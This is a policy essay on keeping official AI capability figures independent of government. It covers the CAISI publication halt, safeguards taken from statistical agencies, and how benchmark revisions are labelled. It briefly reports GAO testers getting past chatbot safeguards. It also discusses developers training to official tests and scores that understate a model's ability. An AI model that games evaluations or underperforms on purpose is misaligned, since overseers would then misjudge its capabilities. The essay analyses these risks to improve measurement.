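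BLS is weaker, however. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. In 2025 it reduced its sample of consumer prices and dropped about 350 producer price indexes because it lacked resources. The causes were years of low funding and the mass departures of federal workers in 2025, not the dismissal. But a government that wanted to end an awkward series could underfund and understaff the agency on purpose, and it would be hard to tell that the harm was deliberate.

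### What the dismissal cost

Two weeks after the dismissal, a poll by Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 47% of American voters considered BLS data at least somewhat reliable and 46% did not. The poll has no earlier reading for comparison, so it can't show that trust fell. Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* argues that trust had been declining for years.

Bloom and colleagues tried to measure the effect another way, using an index of economic policy uncertainty based on how many newspaper articles mention the subject. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal and 378.0 in the week that began with it. They then removed the part of the rise that probably had other causes.

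| Step | Rise in the index |
|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 126.8 |
| Without the rise that job revisions of this size usually bring | 118.4 |
| Dismissal's share, if it matches the 18.6% of articles on uncertainty that mentioned McEntarfer or BLS | 22.0 |
| Dismissal's share, if it matches the 70.4% of articles that named McEntarfer, among those naming her or Adriana Kugler | 83.4 |

Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, announced her resignation the same afternoon. Bloom and colleagues prefer the lower estimate because trade policy and other news also raised uncertainty that week. Using earlier research on how uncertainty affects the economy, they estimate the lost output at roughly $20 billion. EconoFact's *The Cost of Politicizing Economic Statistics* (2026) gives their estimate of more than 30,000 lost jobs.

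These figures are rough. Switching between the two ways of counting articles changes the result almost fourfold, and neither shows what would have happened without the dismissal. Bloom and colleagues also calculate that trust in official statistics brings about $25 in benefits for every $1 of the agency's budget. This ratio compares the damage from one event with a year's spending, so it doesn't mean that one more dollar would produce another $25 of benefits. One of the researchers, Erica Groshen, is a former BLS commissioner. The study is better evidence that the dismissal caused damage than of how much it caused.

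Removals at less prominent agencies attract far less attention. In 2005 Larry Greenfeld, who directed the Bureau of Justice Statistics, lost his job after refusing to alter a summary of a traffic-stop survey to suit political appointees. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage BLS Commissioner Firing* found only about eight articles on his removal. The dispute was over how to describe the data, and a similar dispute could arise over a report on what an AI model can do.

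### The halt at CAISSI

CAISI had leadership problems before officials stopped its reports. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

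The order to stop publishing came in June from officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the halt was to last while the government carried out the president's executive order on testing models before release. Cairncross and his allies wanted the tests to give more weight to security, since new models could carry out cyberattacks. Some officials instead saw a struggle for control, because the executive order gave a new group work that the centre already did. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

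The centre continued to test models for the government. It also seems to have published a little, since its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated July. If officials allowed reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, the public might get a distorted picture even if every published report were accurate. There is too little evidence to know whether officials have such a rule.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official said the appointment had been temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent agency, NIST, took over as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The White House's framework for testing models was still secret in early October, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press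 White House on still-secret AI framework*.

The centre became CAISSI after Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence". In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If the report is right, one of the officials who stopped the centre's publications would now supervise its leaders.

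On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two unnamed former officials who said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The centre seems not to have resumed regular publication by early December.

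There is a reasonable case for the move. Supporters told Associated Press that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It had little influence before. Transformer reports that the centre's tests barely affected the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models, and that the decision came out of a contest between people the president listened to. If the centre reports to the White House, officials there might at least read its results.

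But a statistical office has to be able to publish figures the president dislikes, and advising him privately can get in the way, because an adviser has to keep his confidence. CAISSI measured independently of developers, choosing its own tests and finding weaknesses that their results had not shown, but government officials could still stop it from publishing its reports.

### The safeguards in official statistics

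The UN's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, set the general standard. Under them, agencies should publish useful figures impartially and choose their methods on professional grounds. Agencies may also comment publicly on misuse of their figures. The principles are not binding, so their effect depends on each country's laws and habits.

A *release calendar* makes interference visible. A directive from the White House budget office requires American agencies to announce the release dates of their main economic indicators in advance. In the UK, a department's senior statistician, not its minister, decides when to publish. CAISSI had no release calendar, so the public learned of the halt from anonymous officials.

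Limits on *early access* give politicians less time to prepare a favourable story or press for changes. The US president's economic advisers usually see the jobs figures the day before publication, and officials are not supposed to comment on them until after they are published. About an hour before the release in June 2018, Trump posted that he was looking forward to the numbers, and traders took this as a sign of good news. The UK's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers routine early access to its figures in 2017, but other UK departments may still allow early access of up to 24 hours.

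A *fixed term* is meant to keep the chief statistician in office through an election or the release of unwelcome figures. The president could still dismiss McEntarfer with more than two years left of her four-year term as BLS commissioner, because the law lets the president end that term early. The president must give Congress written reasons 60 days before dismissing the head of the Census Bureau, which at least allows time for objections. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has a 15-year term, and the president alone cannot end it.

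A *separate regulator* can defend a statistics agency against ministers, and also criticise it. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation answers to Parliament and can publicly challenge a minister who misuses a figure. It can also withdraw official accreditation. In 2014, the UK Statistics Authority removed the "National Statistics" label from police-recorded crime figures because it doubted the underlying data. The regulator is only partly separate, because it belongs to the same authority as the Office for National Statistics. The United States has no equivalent regulator, and its chief statistician works in the White House budget office.

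| Safeguard | BLS | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional control of methods | Yes, under federal statistical rules | In practice, with no guarantee in law | In practice, with no guarantee in law |
| Fixed release calendar | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on early access | Yes, but the president sees figures early | No published rule | No published rule |
| Fixed term for the head | Four years, which the president can cut short | No | No |
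| Separate regulator | No | Not in practice | No |

AISI, the UK's testing institute, has hardly more formal protection than CAISSI. It sits inside a government department, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Even so, it keeps publishing. On 1 December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Closeness to the government need not stop an institute from publishing, but AISI can publish only while ministers allow it.

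The UK could probably strengthen AISI's position without a new law. If the department released AISI's main results as official statistics, its senior statistician would control the release dates and the regulator could examine the methods. CAISI would need legislation from Congress. Transformer notes that the centre's responsibilities are not written into law, and describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would change this. The law would also have to specify what the centre must publish and how often, because officials could otherwise tell even a permanent centre not to publish.

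### Who could do the work?

A statistical agency has the best safeguards. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* says that BLS is part of the Labor Department but operates independently of it, with mostly career staff. But a statistical agency would have to hire specialists or pay a laboratory to test models.

A *regulator* can have stronger powers over companies, but it isn't necessarily more independent of politicians. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. Its leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Companies might also be less frank with a body that can punish them.

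The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, proposes in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that the Commerce Department sponsor a laboratory to study and test AI models. The laboratory would be a *federally funded research and development centre*. The government pays for such a centre under a long-term contract, and an outside organisation, such as a university, runs it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory works this way.

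The main advantage would be higher pay. New PhDs often earn twice the federal pay cap at an AI company, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. The laboratory would not have to follow federal hiring rules and could let researchers publish their work. A small version with a few dozen people might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full version, the proposal's comparison is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million. Setting up the laboratory would take 12 to 18 months.

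The proposal offers less protection from political pressure. The Commerce Department would fund the laboratory and set its goals, which include promoting American AI exports. The Federation wants sponsors to choose what the laboratory studies and the laboratory to choose how, but it admits that the Energy Department's closer oversight of its own centres led to complaints of micromanagement. Unless its contract guaranteed the right to publish, officials could stop the laboratory's reports as easily as they stopped CAISI's.

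An *international body* would not depend on a single government, although its members could still withhold money or access. It can confirm a national agency's figures, but it may not be able to protect the people who produced them. Andreas Georgiou, the head of Greece's statistical office, revised his country's 2009 deficit upwards, and Eurostat accepted his figures. Greek prosecutors still pursued him for years, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval.

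| Home | Independence | Technical skill | Access to companies | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Best rules, but its head may be easy to dismiss | Strong on surveys, weak on testing models | Can compel survey answers | BLS: $704 million in 2025, for all its work |
| Testing institute | Depends on ministers | Strong on testing models | Mostly voluntary | CAISSI: $10–15 million; AISI: roughly $80–90 million |
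| Regulator | Varies, and it also has rules to enforce | Would need to hire testers | Can compel records if the law allows | Taxes, or fees from companies |
| Federally funded research centre | Depends on its contract and its sponsor | Could pay more than the government | Voluntary unless a law says otherwise | A few tens of millions to about $130 million |
| International body | No single government in control | Could borrow experts from its members | Depends on members and companies | Members' contributions |

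The Associated Press and Transformer both put AISI's budget between $80 million and $90 million. They give different ratios between AISI's budget and CAISSI's mainly because Transformer adds half of a two-year government loan to CAISSI's $10 million. The bill before Congress would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million, still less than a quarter of AISI's budget.

No single institution has all the advantages, which is another reason to divide the work between a statistical agency and a testing institute or research centre. A government that wanted to suppress all the statistics would then have to silence both. Both should follow the same rules on release dates.

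Congress could also use GAO, which works for it and not for the president. In November GAO published the results of tests in which its investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in less than 12 hours each. The tests were undercover, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), so GAO did not need the developers' permission. GAO acknowledged that it had made too few attempts to compare the platforms. It ran the tests because a senator asked for them, so a regular series would need a standing request from Congress.

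### Needing the companies' people and permission

All of these bodies would recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies they would test. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. These experts know how models behave and where a developer's tests may be weak, but they may also own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. An agency can make them sell the shares and keep them away from tests of that company's models. Burns's removal shows that a government can also use an expert's past employer as a reason to get rid of him.

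Developers can also put pressure on a publisher by limiting what it sees. A testing institute that publishes an unwelcome score may get later or narrower access to the next model. This gives it a reason to soften its reports even if no minister interferes. A legal right of access would help, and so would a rule requiring the institute to list each model it could not test and explain why.

Some of the strongest support for CAISI comes from the industry. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and responsibility, and discussed the agency's future with administration officials. The support may well be sincere, but an agency that relies on companies to defend its budget will find it harder to publish test results that damage them.

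## How should AI figures be labelled, revised and corrected?

Published AI figures already change, but their publishers have no common vocabulary for explaining why. They need three labels: planned revision, correction of a mistake, and *change of definition*, for when a publisher keeps a figure's name but starts measuring something slightly different. A correction replaces the old figure. After a change of definition, the old figure may still be right, but it isn't directly comparable with the new one.

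### Six changes in 2026

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program contained a penalty that made the curves slightly too flat, so strong models appeared to reach 50% success on longer tasks than they did. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This was a correction, because the models and tasks had not changed.

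In January METR changed the definition of its measure, expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledged that the new tasks probably had a different mix of difficulty, which slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. The update also included corrections, since some of the edits fixed faulty scoring.

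ARC Prize changed the scoring of its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in April, a month after their launch. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that it now compares models with the median person on each level instead of the second-best. It also raised the maximum score on a level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline and updated 15 games. If the second-best person finishes a level in 20 moves and the median person in 30, a model that needs 30 moves used to fall short of the baseline and now matches it. Between the March and April versions of ARC Prize's launch paper, the best score rose from 0.37% to 0.50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader. This was mainly a change of definition, since the old scoring rule wasn't a mistake.

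The change in AISI's doubling time for the length of cyber tasks is partly a revision, because the data include new models, and partly a change of definition, because the new estimate covers a shorter period. The 2025 trends report put the doubling time at eight months, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gave 4.7 months. The length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. But the trends report's series began in early 2023, while the 4.7 months covers only the period since late 2024, so both estimates could be right.

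Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Those results were new observations, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a faster trend. AISI had made the 4.7-month estimate internally in February, so the two models had already beaten that trend by the time the public saw the estimate.

In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page informed users that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The final figure was 42%. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and announced the new version to subscribers in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

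Some models have been tested only on the old version of the benchmark. Epoch AI rescales their scores for use in its index, as described in its *Included benchmarks*. In the easier tiers, 43% of the problems had errors, so a perfect model would have scored about 57%. A score of 30% becomes 30 ÷ 57, or about 53%. This assumes that no model got credit for a faulty problem and that the faulty problems were as hard as the others.

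The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on 59 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the score of another that nobody has retested, according to its *FAQ*. These changes are revisions, and they are usually small compared with the index's uncertainty. For example, GPT-4's score of 126.2 in Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

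In November, Epoch AI also changed its statistical method to improve those intervals, according to its *Our latest work*. That was a revision too, because the improvement was planned. But the index combined nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so its meaning has probably shifted a little as well.

| Change in 2026 | Kind | How the publisher announced it | Is the earlier version available? |
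|---|---|---|---|
| METR's new tasks, January | Mainly change of definition | Post with old and new values side by side | Yes, with the data |
| METR's modelling fix, March | Correction | Dated line in an update log, then a long explanation 17 days later | Yes, in the January post |
| ARC-AGI-3 rescoring, April | Mainly change of definition | Dated changelog | Yes, in the March version of the paper |
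| AISI's doubling time, May | Part revision, part change of definition | Post that gave both estimates | Yes, in the trends report |
| FrontierMath, June | Correction | Warning a month ahead, then a changelog | Yes, through a link |
| Epoch AI's index, all year | Revision | Standing notice, and a report on the new method | Only in part |

Epoch AI doesn't seem to offer a dated archive of the whole index. Some past values can still be found in old articles. For example, a September item listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page includes GPT-6 Astra's value of 166.

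METR keeps its original 2025 series beside the current one and publishes its data and code. However, an example in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which was its value in the old series. An official publisher could avoid this confusion by printing beside every number which version of the series it comes from.

It could also copy the blunt wording in the *Changelog* (2026) of NCRI, a benchmark index. Users could convert old scores to the new scale with a simple formula after one release, but for the September release the *Changelog* stated that old and new numbers "may not share a table" and that no conversion existed.

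### When a first score is a lower bound

Revisions to GDP only improve the measurement of something that has already happened, whereas testers can return to the same AI model with better tools and get a higher score. UK AISI compared models that had only basic tools with the best agents that outside developers had built around such models. On one set of software tasks, the gap was largest in late 2024, when the better tools raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

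Limits on computing have a similar effect. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt at its shorter cyber tasks so it can compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

GDP revisions average close to zero, but later work on tools and prompts will mostly raise a model's best score, so an agency should expect its revisions to be positive on average. Publishing that average would show users how much a score typically rises in the year after a model's release.

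"At least" would be the wrong label for some figures, however, because they may be too high. METR relies on estimates for the length of many tasks, and it calculates that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks it lists as longest probably include many that it has overestimated, which would make the strongest models' time horizons too long. One rough adjustment for this cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, although METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain. The published 12 hours could therefore be too high for this reason, or too low because METR's tools were weak.

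A later version of a model also needs its own entry. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had recorded this as a revision to the earlier version's score, readers would have credited that version with an ability it may not have had.

### Linking an old test to a harder one

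Unlike GDP, a test score has a ceiling of 100%. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to reach that ceiling within one to three years. Scores become less informative before then. In a simplified model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points.

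The agency then needs a harder test and a way to join the two series. Suppose models P, Q and R take both the old test, A, and the new one, B, while model S takes only B. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Score on A | Odds on A | Score on B | Odds on B | Odds on A ÷ odds on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 1 | 10% | 1/9 | 9 |
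| Q | 75% | 3 | 25% | 1/3 | 9 |
| R | 90% | 9 | 50% | 1 | 9 |
| S | Not tested | 27 (calculated) | 75% | 3 | 9 (assumed) |

A model's odds are nine times as high on A as on B. S has odds of 3 on B, so its odds on A should be 27, a score of about 96%.

The odds triple from each model to the next, although the scores on test A rise by 25 points, then 15, then 6, which alone would suggest that progress is slowing. If the agency sets P at 100 and adds 10 points for each tripling, the linked scores are 100, 110, 120 and 130. The equal steps come partly from the choice of scale, and they don't mean that usefulness or danger increases by the same amount with each model.

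Real ratios would not agree so closely, and an error in the link affects every later figure. Suppose the training data for P, Q and R had included some of test A's questions, and the true ratio was 6. S and all its successors would then appear almost 4 points too high compared with older models that took only test A. Testing more new models on B would not reduce that error.

Epoch AI links its 59 benchmarks in much the same way, using a method developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also accounts for some benchmarks separating models more sharply than others, which the invented example ignores. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on the WeirdML benchmark, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

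METR's new tasks were harder to link to its old ones. Estimates rose for recent models but fell for GPT-4, so no single conversion factor would have worked. METR retested 14 of its 33 models, and for its long-run trend it carried over the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Some other models were no longer publicly available. An agency should run the old and new tests on several of the same models well before the old test reaches its ceiling. It should include some open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw copies the agency has already downloaded.

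### A specimen release

The release below is for publication on 25 February 2027. All its numbers, dates and models are invented.

| | National compute stock | Training compute of Model X | Hacking score of Model X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 4.0 million H100-equivalents on 31 December 2026 | 6×10²⁶ FLOP | 62% |
| Range | 3.2 to 5.0 million | 4.2×10²⁶ to 7.8×10²⁶ | 55% to 69% |
| What the range covers | Late records and chips moved abroad, but not false records | The developer's stated margin of 30%, but not false reporting | The choice of tasks, but not better tools |
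| Grade of evidence | Independent measurement | Self-report | Independent measurement |
| Status | Provisional | Estimated | Lower bound on what the model can do |
| Method or test conditions | Suppliers' delivery records, converted at each chip's rated 8-bit speed | Developer's logs, including abandoned versions, synthetic data and reinforcement learning | Version of 12 January; 100 private tasks; 10 attempts each; up to 10 million tokens per attempt; standard harness; cheating counts as failure |
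| Next revision | 27 May 2027 | 26 August 2027, after an audit | 27 May 2027, after a retest with better tools |
| Plain sentence | "AI data centres here had about as much computing power as 4 million Nvidia H100 chips. This figure will change as late records arrive." | "The developer reports using about 50% more computing than for its previous model. Nobody else has checked this." | "Model X solved 62% of our hacking tasks. With better tools, the same model might solve more." |

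The agency would need the developer's consent, or a disclosure law, to publish the training figure. That figure is labelled "estimated" rather than "provisional" because the audit might not change it. The range around the hacking score shows how the score might vary with a different choice of tasks under the same conditions, and the score is labelled a "lower bound" because the model might do better under more favourable conditions.

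The release gives a success rate partly because people often misread time horizons, as METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes.

The measured growth of AI computing capacity depends on the unit. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured by 8-bit speed, but 4.6-fold when measured by a new index of how well the chips run AI agents. If an agency switched units without marking the change of definition, readers could mistake the switch for a surge in capacity.

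Each later edition should also break down any change by cause. Suppose the compute stock goes from 4.0 to 4.3 million in May because late records add 0.4 million and the agency removes 0.1 million that it had counted twice. If the agency published only the net increase of 0.3 million, readers would not see that it had made a mistake.

### Would a quarterly figure already be stale?

If the invented country's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the day of publication, which is still inside the published range. By the next quarterly release in May, it would be about 5.9 million, well outside the range. A reader in May who took 4.0 million as the current stock would be too low by about a third, so the agency should print the reference date in the headline and perhaps add a clearly marked projection.

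The figure for Model X's training compute, by contrast, still describes Model X after another developer trains a larger model. It would become outdated only as a record of the largest training run. That could happen quickly, because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate.

The objection is strongest for capability scores. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, but no later model had led for much more than three months, according to the July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A quarterly table could easily show a leader that another model had already passed. Publishing each score as soon as it is ready would help. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so a state institute might promise results within 30 days of getting access to a model.

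Late scores can still show a trend, but an early warning has to arrive before the next model does.

### Would developers train to the official test?

An official score could influence customers, investors and regulators, so developers would have more reason to prepare for the test, though they might do so without intending to cheat. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer that trained its models on similar tasks could raise their measured time horizons much more than their general capabilities.

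Unusual results can be hard to interpret. When METR left out its public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, while most models' horizons barely changed. Nearly all of the drop came from a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. The model also did well on other tasks of the same type, so METR suspects that the result reflects the small number of tasks.

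Keeping the tasks private helps, as long as no developer has special access. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. An official test should have no such arrangement with a developer.

The agency could also write fresh tasks for each edition and compare models' scores on them with their scores on the old ones. Suppose a new model scores 80% on 100 old tasks and 65% on 100 fresh ones. The fresh tasks may be harder, so the agency should also give both sets to models that developers trained before the test existed. If those models score 5 points lower on the fresh tasks, 10 points of the new model's 15-point drop remain unexplained. If each of the new model's scores has a standard error of 4 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so 100 tasks of each kind would be too few to establish that the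 developer had trained to the test.

Training a model on the skills a test measures doesn't distort the statistic if the model acquires those skills. A model that has learned to break into networks should get a high hacking score. The score is misleading if it rises but the model does no better on unfamiliar networks. If a high score brought new restrictions, developers might prefer a low one. The agency would then have to check for scores that understate a model's ability as well as scores that overstate it.
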